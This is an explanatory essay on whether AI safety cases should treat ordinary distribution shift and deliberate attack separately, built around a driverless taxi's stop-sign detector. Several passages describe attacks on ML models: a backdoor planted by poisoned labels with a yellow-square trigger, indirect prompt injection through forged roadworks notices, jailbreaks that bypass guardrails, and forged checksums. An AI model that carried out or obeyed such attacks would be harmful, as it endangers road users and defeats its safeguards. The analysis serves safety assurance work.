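# Ordinary change and deliberate attack in AI safety cases: one argument or two?

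## What a safety case claims, and two ways its assumptions can fail

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and the builders of high-rise housing have since adopted it (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which are built around a safety case (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

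The safety argument for a system that contains a machine-learning model can fail because the model's surroundings changed without anyone intending harm, or because someone set out to make the system fail. People who write safety cases disagree about whether to handle these two causes in separate arguments, in a single argument, or in two linked arguments with findings passed between them at set points.

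The definitions below all use one example, a driverless taxi. The taxi has a camera, and a model called the sign detector looks for stop signs in the camera's images. If the sign detector misses a sign, the taxi may drive into a junction without stopping.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) sets out a common format for safety cases with three parts. A claim is a statement about the system that its makers want others to accept. Evidence is the material that supports the claim, such as test results, design documents or experience with earlier systems. The argument links the two, and it should be explicit, because a test result does not establish a claim until someone has explained why the result is relevant.

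The top claim for the sign detector might begin as "the taxi stops at stop signs". That is too vague to test, so the makers claim instead that the detector reports the sign at least 40 metres before the line on at least 999 of 1,000 approaches. (The figures here and below are invented, and a real service would need far better ones.) The argument includes a calculation that a taxi travelling at 50 km/h and braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 32 metres to stop, so a report at 40 metres leaves the computer roughly half a second to react. The evidence is a set of 30,000 recorded approaches. The detector reported the sign too late or never on 18 of them, or 0.06%, which is within the 0.1% limit.

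The step from "0.06% in the recordings" to "under 0.1% on the road" also depends on several conditions. The signs on the road have to look like the signs in the recordings, the lens has to be about as clean, and the camera has to deliver the same sort of image. The taxi has to stay in the city where the makers filmed. Nobody can have tampered with the signs, the recordings or their labels. Bloomfield and colleagues define an assumption as a claim that someone asserts as true without justification, and each of these conditions begins as one. The makers can turn some of them into supported claims, for instance by fitting a device that checks the lens, but the new claims will rest on further assumptions.

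For this reason, a safety case needs upkeep. Feakins and colleagues describe it as a document that engineers start when they design the system and maintain until they retire it. The UN rules similarly require manufacturers to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and then to monitor its performance in use, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

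### Hazards and the operating domain

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, whatever its cause. For the taxi, the hazard is approaching a stop line at speed without having registered the sign. Mud on the lens or tape on the sign can cause this. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety work keeps a system from harming its environment, while security work keeps the environment, often an adversary, from harming the system. The taped sign involves both directions, because a person interferes with the detector and the taxi then endangers anyone crossing the junction. Khlaaf allows for this overlap, noting that a threat, in the security sense, can lead to a hazard or count as a type of hazard. Bloomfield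 and colleagues write more bluntly that systems "are not safe if they are not secure".

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work and the safety case holds. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft UN rules, lists what a manufacturer must describe: geographic limits, type and condition of road, speed limits, weather, lighting, other road users and traffic. None of these covers a person who wants the vehicle to fail. A stop sign that someone has altered with tape, on a dry street at noon in an approved city, is still within every listed limit.

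The safety case guarantees nothing outside the operating domain. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that is physically able to cross a crowded hospital corridor but is ordered to stay out at certain hours. If it enters during those hours, no later guarantee holds, however well it drives.

A system can fail inside its domain even when nothing has changed. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, also use a traffic-sign detector to show this. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the domain, but a rare European sign is inside it, and the training data may include too few pictures of that sign for the model to learn it. Poor training settings can also leave the model unable to detect a sign with plenty of pictures.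 Software bugs are another cause. In YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, Bloomfield and colleagues found unchecked memory operations that could load wrong but plausible-looking numbers into the network. A safety case has to deal with these built-in faults whether it treats change and attack together or separately.

### Ordinary change

Ordinary change is a change in inputs, sensors, data supply or users that is not meant to cause harm. It takes four main forms.

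The first is drift, in which the world moves away from the training data. The road authority introduces a new stop sign design and replaces the old signs over several years, so the share of unfamiliar signs rises month by month. The vehicle's own sensors can also degrade, as when dirt builds up on the lens. Hodge and colleagues also mention camera mountings that wear and begin to vibrate.

An upstream data change is harder to see from the street. The camera's manufacturer issues new firmware that sharpens edges and alters the reds, and the detector now receives images unlike any in its tests, although the camera works correctly. Hodge and colleagues give a simpler example, a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit. The last form is a shifting user population. The taxi service opens in another city, with new passengers, new routes, and signs at different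 heights and behind different trees. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) makes the same point about data, noting that a data set of German road signs is not relevant to a car for British roads.

Engineers describe the statistical side of all four as distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. If *x* is an image and *y* is the correct answer ("stop sign" or "no stop sign"), then P(x) is how often each kind of image turns up, and P(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the image. Their product is the joint distribution, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x), so a shift must change at least one factor.

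A covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues' example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Suppose the sign detector misses 0.1% of signs by day and 2% by night. If 5% of the test approaches took place at night, the overall miss rate in the tests is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.2%. If the company's customers then turn out to want mostly rides home from bars, and 60% of approaches take place at night, the miss rate becomes 0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 2%, or 1.24%. The detector now misses signs about six times as often, although neither the model nor the meaning of any sign has changed.

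In a concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same image now has a different right answer. This would happen if the road authority changed the meaning of a sign from "give way" to "stop". Recognising the sign more accurately would not help.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, adds label shift, in which the proportions of the answers, P(y), change but the distribution of images for each answer, P(x|y), stays the same. Suppose a half-hidden red shape appears in 60% of images with a stop sign and in 3% of images without one. In a city where 2% of images contain a stop sign, Bayes' rule gives a 29% chance that an image with such a shape contains one. In a city where 10% do, the chance is 69%. A detector that reports a sign whenever the chance exceeds 50% should report one in the second city but not in the first. If it still uses the first city's 2% rate in the second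 city, it will fail to report a sign there.

The everyday forms of change do not each match a single term in the notation. A new sign design changes P(x) if it looks unlike any earlier sign, and P(y|x) if it reuses an old look. Hodge and colleagues class blurred cameras as covariate shift, which seems right for a light film of dust. A thick smear probably changes P(y|x) too, because a grey patch at the roadside used to mean that no sign was there, and now it may be hiding one.

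### Deliberate attack

A deliberate attack is an action by someone who intends the system to fail or to serve the attacker's ends. The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST. It classifies attacks by their stage, the attacker's goal, and the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. It does not cover flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy.

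An evasion attack alters the inputs to a finished model. The best-known form is a small change, optimised by computer to fool the model, and Vassilev and colleagues cite cases in which a vision system mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that an attacker can simply cover the sign instead.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data. For example, the attacker might add pictures of stop signs that have a small yellow square on them and are labelled "speed limit". The detector then passes its tests, which contain no yellow squares, but fails at any junction where the attacker has stuck one on the stop sign. Vassilev and colleagues call this a backdoor. To use one, the attacker usually needs to control both the training data and the later input.

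A language model may follow instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to read. The sign detector doesn't read such text, but the taxi company might use a language model to update the detector's map of expected signs from roadworks notices. An attacker could then publish a notice containing a hidden instruction to delete a sign from the map. Vassilev and colleagues classify such attacks as indirect prompt injection.

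Anyone arguing that a system withstands attack first has to specify which attack. A threat model is a description of who might attack, and with what access, knowledge, resources and aim. One threat model for the taxi describes a passer-by with a roll of tape who knows nothing about the detector, and another describes a contractor who labels the training images. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes method to get round it, so if a filter catches yellow squares, the attacker may switch to green ones.

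The notation for distribution shift does not represent intent. A stop sign with tape on it is still a stop sign, so P(y|x) is unchanged and the attack formally counts as a covariate shift, just as nightfall does. But nightfall changes P(x) regardless of the detector's weaknesses. An attacker who can study the detector chooses images because the detector gets them wrong, so the new P(x) depends on the model, and also on the defence if the attacker is adaptive.

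Ashmore and colleagues draw the line differently. They divide the inputs a model can accept into those it may receive in its normal environment, those it may receive when another part of the system has failed, and those it may receive under attack. An image with a fly on the lens belongs to the first set, and one taken through a cracked lens belongs to the second. But their definitions allow the sets to overlap. For example, a dark strip across an image might have identical pixels whether it came from mud or an attacker's tape.

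### The grey area

Intent is sometimes hard to discover, and sometimes it is clear but fits neither definition well. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes casual users who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a failure of this sort.

Similar cases arise with the taxi. Suppose a curious passer-by holds up a printed stop sign to see whether the taxi will brake. The act meets the definition of an attack because the person wants the detector to err. On a literal reading, it also meets the definition of an ordinary change because the person means no harm. Now suppose a prankster who has never heard of driverless taxis covers a stop sign with football stickers. For the detector this is an ordinary change, even though the police would call it vandalism and the result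 may look just like a planned attack.

The insider is the hardest of these cases to classify. Suppose an engineer notices that reds look dull and, meaning to help, loads a firmware setting that no one has approved. Judged by her intent, this is an upstream data change, but the measures that would have stopped her, access rights and a log of who altered what, come from security. Ashmore and colleagues group ordinary change and security together when they write that data sets need protection against "unintentional and unauthorised changes".

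### What it can mean to treat the causes separately

The proposal to treat ordinary change and attack separately can apply at five levels of the work.

| Level | Apart | Together |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | One claim for ordinary conditions, another for interference | One claim that the taxi stops at signs |
| Hazard analysis | One study starts from faults and conditions, another from attackers and their access | One list of hazards, with every known cause under each |
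| Evidence | Night and dirty-lens tests count for one branch, tape and poisoning trials for the other | Any result may count for any branch |
| Monitors | One alarm for unfamiliar images, another for tampering | One alarm, whatever the cause |
| Teams | Safety engineers and security engineers, with their own reviewers | One group answers for all of it |

A person can consistently accept some of these splits and reject others. Qi and colleagues insist that risk management must cover both safety and security, which supports combining the work at the top level. But they also observe that the two fields draw on different expertise, and they would judge a safeguard's performance against accidents separately from its performance against adversaries.

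If the taxi company keeps one top claim but splits the hazard analysis between two teams, someone has to check that the two lists of hazards together cover everything. Both lists could easily omit the engineer with her unapproved firmware, because the safety team may assume that all firmware has gone through approval, and the security team may be looking only for people who mean harm.

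## The view that the two causes need separate arguments

People who favour separate arguments think ordinary change and deliberate attack each need their own claims, methods and evidence, and usually their own experts. The taxi company would make one argument about worn lenses and new cities, and another about tape, poisoned labels and stolen passwords.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A system can have either property without the other, so evidence for one does not establish the other. A self-driving car may be safe in normal conditions but still vulnerable to a hacker taking control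 of it remotely, and a medical system may protect its data well but be unsafe for patients because of built-in bias.

### The checksum and the secret key

Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, which may change some of the bits. To catch such changes, she adds a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob recomputes the checksum from the message he received and rejects the message if the two checksums differ.

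A toy example with invented codes shows how far this protects him. Suppose the taxi company radios its taxis a four-bit code for each junction, where 1101 means there is a stop sign and 1001 means there isn't. The checksum is the remainder from a long division that uses only the digits 0 and 1, without carrying or borrowing (a cyclic redundancy check, or CRC). The sender adds three zeros to the message, divides by 1011 and keeps the remainder. For 1101 the remainder is 001, so the sender transmits 1101 001. If noise flips the second bit, the taxi receives 1001 001. Its computer divides 1001000 by 1011, gets a remainder of 110 instead of 001, and requests the message again.

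Noise can corrupt seven bits in 127 ways. Fifteen of these pass the check because they turn one valid transmission into another, and all fifteen flip at least three bits. If the line flips each bit independently one time in a thousand, a wrong message gets through about seven times in a billion.

An attacker does not need to wait for one of the fifteen to occur by chance. The rule is public, so she writes 1001, works out that its checksum is 110, and sends 1001 110. Noise would make this particular four-bit change to the original about once in a trillion messages, but she can make it whenever she likes, and the taxi will drive on as if the junction had no stop sign. The figure of seven in a billion is still correct for noise, but it does not apply to her attack.

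Alice needs a message authentication code, or MAC, to protect against the attacker. She computes a tag from the message and a secret key, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), and Bob checks the tag with his own copy of the key. Someone without the key can still write a false message but has to guess the tag. If the tag is 128 bits long, a guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries.

The two arguments rest on different assumptions. The argument for the checksum depends on a measured error rate and some reason to think that errors occur independently, while the one for the MAC depends on a sound algorithm and a key that nobody has leaked. An engineer could measure errors on the line for ten years without learning whether a contractor had copied the key.

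The comparison is less helpful to the separate view in another respect, because a MAC also catches noise. An accidental flip spoils the match just as a forgery does, so the company could install one mechanism for both causes. A defender of separate arguments can reply that the two causes still require different reasons for trusting the mechanism and different responses to its alarms. Sending the message again usually works after a burst of noise, but it won't help if an attacker is corrupting every message.

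The sign detector also has no equivalent of Bob's MAC, because no secret key links the road authority's signs to the taxi's camera. It has to rely on other defences against a person with tape, and nobody can state their strength as exactly as the MAC's.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Qi and colleagues compare safety and security in their objectives, threat models, framing of problems, and governance. On objectives, they discuss a dispute about jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to bypass a language model's guardrails. Critics point out that a jailbroken model's bomb-building instructions are naive and impractical, so the jailbreak poses little hazard. From a security perspective, the guardrail is a critical property of the system, and breaking it is already a failure. Qi and colleagues defend this abstraction by arguing that the hazards will probably grow as models become more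 powerful. By the same reasoning, a security engineer would record a failure if a researcher fooled the sign detector in an empty car park, even though nobody was at risk.

Their contrast between threat models affects what kind of mathematics is appropriate. If no adversary is present, Qi and colleagues consider the risks relatively stable once someone has identified them, and a large enough data set gives reasonable estimates of the common faults. Engineers can then minimise the average loss:

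min over θ of E[*L*(θ, *x*, *y*)]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, *L* for the cost of its error on image *x* with correct answer *y*, and E for the average over the images that it will meet. With an adversary present, the aim is to minimise the greatest loss that the adversary can cause. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, puts this into practice:

min over θ of E[max over δ in Δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)]

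The set Δ contains every alteration δ that the threat model allows. The average over images remains, but the attacker now picks the worst alteration for each image.

These two aims can favour different models. In the invented figures below, both detectors are used on the same roads, and a yellow square appears on a stop sign by accident on one approach in a million.

| Sign | Share of approaches | Detector A misses | Detector B misses |
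|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Dirty | almost 1% | 2% | 3% |
| With a yellow square | 1 in a million | 100% | 5% |
| Average | | 0.04% | 0.13% |
| Worst case | | 100% | 5% |

Detector A meets the company's limit of 0.1% on ordinary roads and detector B does not. But anyone with yellow stickers can make A fail at every junction. Qi and colleagues describe the same effect, noting that an attacker who controls a way for the system to fail might exploit it every time, even if it happens by accident only once in a million times.

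The conflict also occurs in real models. Qi and colleagues cite work showing that adversarial training and the related method of randomised smoothing make models more robust in the worst case but less accurate on ordinary inputs. If separate teams each improve their own figure, neither is responsible for choosing between A and B. But whoever chooses needs to see both figures, because a single blended score would hide the trade-off.

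The standard of proof also differs. The detector met its target despite failing on 18 of 30,000 recorded approaches. In security research, according to Qi and colleagues, a single adaptive attack that gets past a defence often largely discredits it.

Pairing safety with averages works better for some ordinary causes than for others. Khlaaf points out that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software fails systematically, because of its design. She doubts that anyone can quantify the novel failures of machine-learning systems the way engineers quantify failures in older control systems. An average is therefore a better summary of mud on the lens than of a flaw in training that nobody has found. People also dispute whether anyone can put a likelihood on an attack at all.

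### Harms without an attacker

Khlaaf bases her case for different methods on her distinction between directions of harm. Threat modelling protects the system from its environment, so it can miss harm that the system does to others. One of her examples is a language model whose text encodes bias in ways that harm some groups more than others. The model can cause this harm without anyone having broken in, and while doing just what its makers specified.

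The taxi can cause harm in this way too. Suppose it obeys every stop sign but brakes so late and so hard that the cars behind keep running into it. A threat model would not reveal this problem, because no one has tampered with the camera, the map or the software. A hazard analysis starts from the collision and works back to the braking.

Khlaaf also objects to ranking AI harms with scoring schemes taken from computer security. Proposals for AI "bug bounties", which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, would use schemes such as DREAD, a checklist for scoring threats. These schemes rate individual vulnerabilities rather than threats to the design as a whole, and Khlaaf cites several studies that found the scores subjective.

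She makes a similar complaint about red teaming. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers often use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model. Khlaaf would call this boundary or stress testing. A reader who sees "red-teamed" in a safety case may assume that the company has tested its readiness for an attack when it has only looked for harmful outputs.

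Khlaaf separates the two fields less sharply than Lin and colleagues do. She says that a threat can count as a hazard, so safety frameworks can often include threat models when harm is the main concern. Her view supports using different tools, but it would place the security work inside a larger safety assessment.

### What a security argument has to contain

Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, describes how the two arguments differ in content. Typical safety evidence includes failure rates and proof that the analysis has covered the hazards. Typical security evidence includes coverage of the threats, blocked attack paths, the handling of vulnerabilities and the effectiveness of controls. Engineers get the safety evidence from hazard analysis and validation. They get the security evidence from attack trees (diagrams of the steps an attacker could take to reach a goal) and penetration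 tests, in which hired experts try to break in.

In a security argument for the taxi, the top claim might be that nobody outside the company can change the detector's software. The supporting claims would be about the signature on each update, how the signing key is kept and which staff can use it, not about stop signs. A claim of this kind can also fail overnight if someone publishes a new way round the signature check, even though the taxi and the streets have not changed.

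*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches a free-standing argument about attackers. The argument is that an AI model with safeguards does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm through misuse above a set threshold. It includes the time the developer has to notice a growing risk and change the deployment before the risk crosses the threshold, with one month as a placeholder. An argument about attackers can therefore include a risk limit like those used in safety work, but it also has to show that the defender can respond fast enough.

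*Security assurance cases* (2021), a review of 51 papers on structured arguments for security, found much discussion of why these arguments matter but little concrete help with building and maintaining them. The available methods also lacked validation and software tools. A company that opts for separate arguments may therefore have less guidance for its security team than for its safety team.

### How one concern crowds out the other

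Qi and colleagues warn that conflating safety and security can lead an organisation to give either one too little attention. If it cares mainly about strong adversaries, it may reject a cheap safeguard because a determined attacker could get past it, even though the safeguard would have prevented many accidents. It may also overlook what an attacker could do if its main concern is accidents.

They offer a word count as evidence. In Meta's 2023 report on the language model Llama 2, "safety" appears 299 times and "security" five times, never about the security of AI. This evidence is weak, since a report can discuss attacks under the heading of safety. The history of medical devices is more persuasive. American manufacturers already had a framework for managing safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity.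 Congress required it by law in 2022.

Language can add to the problem. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and Zhao proposes that engineers keep it for safety and use *anbao* for security. Russian also has one word for both, and Qi and colleagues describe how these shared words complicated nuclear cooperation. The United States could often share safety techniques with other countries, but sharing security techniques risked exposing its weak points, so negotiators had to specify which they meant. A single argument for the taxi could raise the same difficulty, because the company might gladly publish its tests with dirty lenses but have good reason to withhold a list of working attacks.

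Differences in governance also support separate arguments. Qi and colleagues note that in aviation, safety work covers maintenance standards and operating procedures, while security work covers passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors, and that the two need different experts and resources. Legal responsibility may differ too. In the United States, a company that fitted no guardrails to its model could be liable for the harm the model causes. If the company followed best practice and users attacked the model and got past its guardrails, the causal link between the company and the harm might no longer hold.

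The writers cited here support separate analysis of safety and security under common management. Qi and colleagues want both concerns managed and say security is often a precondition for safety, because an attacker can disable a safety measure. Lin and colleagues call for unified risk management in place of "siloed approaches", with monitoring for both dangerous anomalies and signs of compromise. *Physical AI* (2026), a recent survey of robots and other machines, also distinguishes safety from security but discusses deliberate attacks in its chapter on safety.

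### Unknown intent, pranks and excluded attacks

A division by intent is hard to apply when nobody knows the intent. An engineer who finds a dark strip across an image may never learn whether mud or tape put it there. Supporters of separate arguments can answer that the company writes its safety case before the failure, so it doesn't need to identify a culprit. One argument covers changes that arise regardless of the detector's weaknesses, and the other covers changes that someone chooses to exploit them. A strip of unknown origin is relevant to both, so both teams should receive the image. This answer seems sound, but it replaces Lin and colleagues' definition by motive with one based on how the inputs arise.

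Pranks test that revised definition. The passer-by who holds up a printed stop sign might be classed as an attacker with little skill, or as one more oddity of city streets that the company can count per thousand kilometres. Either treatment can work while such stunts are rare. If a video of the stunt spreads and a thousand teenagers copy it, none of them will have studied the detector. But the stunts that spread are the ones that work, so together the teenagers behave rather like an adaptive attacker. A supporter would say that the company should then move the prank from the first argument to the second, which is reasonable provided someone notices the change and revises both arguments.

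The most serious objection is that a safety argument which leaves out attack may prove very little. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that safety cases may address only some risks and threat models and omit important ones. In Zhao's own example, a safety case claims that a vehicle has mitigations for every hazardous scenario its makers identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on software updates and installs one that changes a perception threshold. This security threat defeats the safety claim.

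Zhao replies that the example is a reason to keep the concepts apart. If reviewers have only one word for both, they may ask whether the hazard analysis was complete and never ask for a threat model or proof that the signature check works. Zhao answers the general complaint that safety and security are intertwined with a comparison to medicine, where doctors distinguish causes, symptoms and treatments even though these are intertwined too.

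The reply succeeds only if the taxi company states what its safety argument leaves out. The company can claim that the detector reports the sign in time on at least 999 of 1,000 approaches, provided that the taxi is running approved software. It then has to show in the security argument that this condition holds, using evidence about signatures, keys and access. If it cannot, the taxis may no longer be running the software that had a 0.06% miss rate on the recordings.

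## The view that one argument should cover every cause

Some engineers would write one argument instead of two that depend on each other. They would organise it by the losses the company wants to prevent and list every cause under the loss it could produce. A dirty lens and a taped sign would then both be listed as reasons why the taxi might drive through a stop sign.

The idea comes from two groups. Nancy Leveson of MIT and her colleagues developed a hazard analysis method based on control theory, and she and William Young, a US Air Force officer, extended it to cover attacks. Robin Bloomfield and others at the British consultancy Adelard started from existing safety cases and asked what an attacker could do to each part of them.

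### Why intent might not matter

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) argues that safety and security professionals share one problem, preventing losses. It calls for analysts to concentrate less on threats and more on the structure of the system that lets a threat cause damage. Intent looks like a poor way to divide the work, because investigators may never establish it. The taxi's designers also have little influence over who attacks it or why, but they decide how it behaves when its information about the road is wrong.

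In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson (2020) defines safety as freedom from accidents, and an accident as any undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss. The people with a stake in the system decide what counts as a loss. Her definition of safety includes security because it does not mention causes. She also treats a hazard as basically equivalent to what security engineers call a vulnerability, a weakness that leaves a product open to loss. She admits that people can define these words however they like, so she judges definitions by whether they lead to better engineering.

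Some security engineers use much the same definition. NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) defines security as freedom from the conditions that can cause a loss of assets with unacceptable consequences. This wording was chosen to match a common definition of safety. Its list of adversities includes attackers, human error, faulty components and natural disasters. But NIST's vocabulary of attacks on machine learning leaves out failures without an adversary, so NIST uses both approaches.

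### How a false belief causes an accident

Older models treat an accident as a chain of failures, each causing the next. Leveson thinks they miss accidents in which every part meets its specification. In her own model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents happen when nothing keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. It uses the feedback to build a model of the process's state, then chooses commands that suit that model, even if the model is wrong.

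Thomas (2024) illustrates this with a spacecraft landing. The lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the computer received a signal that the craft had touched down. It switched off the thrusters while the lander was still in the air, and the lander crashed. Nobody had attacked it, but if a saboteur had forged the touchdown signal, the computer would have wrongly registered a landing and sent the same command.

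Leveson's example of an attack is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. In her account, the controller commanded the centrifuges to speed up because it was working from a speed lower than the true one. She argues that the best protections are the same whether a mistake or an attacker caused that error. They include a mechanical speed limiter and an analogue gauge, neither of which depends on the controller's software.

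The model suits machine learning because a trained system often has no broken part. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that an AI system may operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard. The sign detector that misses 2% of signs at night is an example.

### The hazard analysis, applied to the taxi

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method built on this model, and STPA-Sec extends it to security. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists four steps: defining the losses and hazards, modeling the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions, and working out the scenarios that could lead to a loss.

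For the taxi, the main loss is death or injury at a junction. The hazard has to be a state of the taxi, because the company controls the taxi but not the weather or the vandals. One hazard might be that the taxi is too close to a stop line, and moving too fast, to stop before it. This is slightly broader than a hazard based on the taxi failing to register a sign, because it also covers failing brakes. A second hazard is that the taxi stops where the traffic behind does not expect it to.

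In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure. The driving computer controls the brakes. It receives feedback from the speed sensor, the sign detector and the map of expected signs, and its process model includes an estimate of whether a stop sign is ahead. The company's staff are above the computer in the structure. They send it software and map updates and receive its logs.

The third step goes through each command and asks how it could be unsafe. Leveson uses four headings.

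| How the command goes wrong | Example for the taxi |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The computer does not brake as the taxi nears a stop line |
| The controller gives it when it does harm | The computer brakes hard for a sign that isn't there, with a lorry close behind |
| It comes too early or too late | At 50 km/h, the computer starts to brake 10 metres before the line |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The computer releases the brake while the taxi is still rolling |

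The analysts do not need to mention an attacker until the last step, when they ask why the computer might not brake. One possible reason is that it has failed to recognize a stop sign ahead, and that error can arise in several places.

| Source of the false belief | Without an attacker | With an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | A branch has grown across it | Someone has covered it with tape |
| Camera | Dirt has built up on the lens | Someone has sprayed paint on the lens |
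| Detector | The training pictures included too few signs at night | A contractor has poisoned the labels |
| Map | The city has not yet reported a new sign | A forged roadworks notice has removed the sign |

The analysts also have to consider cases where the computer brakes but the taxi doesn't slow down. The road may be icy, or an attacker may have sent a command that disables the brakes.

Leveson works through an aircraft's automatic brakes in the same order. In one unsafe action, the brakes stay off after landing because their controller still registers the aircraft as airborne. That error could come from wheels skimming over a wet runway, a crosswind, slow filtering of the sensor data or a failed switch. To include security, she also asks how an adversary could affect the feedback and other information, and finds four more causes, including a forged wheel-speed signal and a cut in power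 to the sensors.

The taxi company benefits because one protection may deal with a whole row of the table. If the taxi stops at a junction whenever either the camera or the map indicates a stop sign, neither a dirty lens nor tape causes a missed stop as long as the map is right. The internet company Cloudflare applied the same reasoning when it decided to treat its own internal files like outside input.

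AI developers have begun to use the method too. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to advanced general-purpose models and finds causes ranging from a bug in a memory-reset function to a company's conflicting incentives over research progress and security. It credits STPA with not assuming in advance how a failure happens, but acknowledges that other systematic methods might produce similar results. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the rule that if a model's capabilities exceed what its safeguards were set up to handle, the system must detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. This rule fits the single argument well because it applies however the mismatch arose.

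### Adding attack to an existing safety case

Leveson's chapter is about analysis, and a company could analyse all causes together and still write two arguments. She is also not an obvious supporter of safety cases. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) cites her white paper on the limitations of safety assurance and of goal structuring notation, a common way of drawing safety cases.

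In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) make a more direct case for a single written argument. They keep a company's existing safety case and review how attack might affect each claim. They write that the hazards stay the same, but the likelihood that a hazard leads to an accident may change, because analysts can no longer assume a benevolent world.

Their example outlines a safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump. The top claim is that the device delivers its service acceptably. The claims under it concern the present (the supplier delivered the right device, someone configured it correctly, the users are trained) and the future. Considering attack changes some of these claims more than others.

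The top claim needs an explicit threat model, since the original case did not describe the attackers or their resources. It also gains a companion claim that the device does not help anyone attack it or other systems. The claim about the future originally covered only accidental events, such as a failed component, and a second claim now covers malicious ones. The claim about configuration keeps its wording but needs more support, such as independent checks and limits on who can change the settings. The claim that the delivered device is equivalent to the one the evaluators tested also needs more support. For the taxi, that claim would cover the camera firmware, which a supplier might change without notice, whether in good faith or dishonestly.

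The same review covers evidence. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud want the safety case to consider software tools that insert malicious code or deliberately leave out findings. In *Security Informed Safety*, Bloomfield (2019) proposes an explicit claim that the evidence is trustworthy, though he warns that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive". The taxi company's main evidence is that the detector failed on 18 of 30,000 recorded approaches. Besides the ordinary question of whether the recordings resemble the city's streets, a security-informed reviewer asks who could have deleted records of other failures.

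In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher (2020) tried part of the approach on a vehicle much like the one in the running example, a converted golf cart meant to serve as a taxi on private land. They used a hazard and operability study, or Hazop, in which a team takes each flow of data and asks what happens if it stops, arrives late or carries wrong values. They included malicious acts among the possible causes. They assumed attackers would have sophisticated skills and expert knowledge, since anyone could buy such a vehicle and practise on it.

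The team recorded two causes of the failure "no image from camera", faulty hardware and tampering with the lens. Both led to the same hazard, a needless emergency stop. The team listed the same protections for both, including a cross-check with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It also recommended diagnostics for a dead camera feed and for poor image quality.

One hazard record does cover both kinds of cause here, but the example favours the single-argument view because a blocked lens gives a poor image whatever blocked it. Tape on a stop sign, however, can give a sharp image with the wrong content, which an image-quality check would probably pass. The vehicle was also a research prototype, and the team carried out only one of the seven steps in the process.

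### What one argument can catch

Covering the causes together helps most when a protection against one makes the system more vulnerable to another. Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016), in *Security-Informed Safety*, point out that many railways and power plants stop when something goes wrong. Stopping is usually the safe choice, but it gives an attacker a relatively easy way to take the system out of service. A taxi that pulls over whenever its lens looks dirty has the same weakness, because a few people could halt the fleet by smearing mud on the lenses. In the golf-cart study, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher noted that false data might trigger the emergency brake in the middle of a junction.

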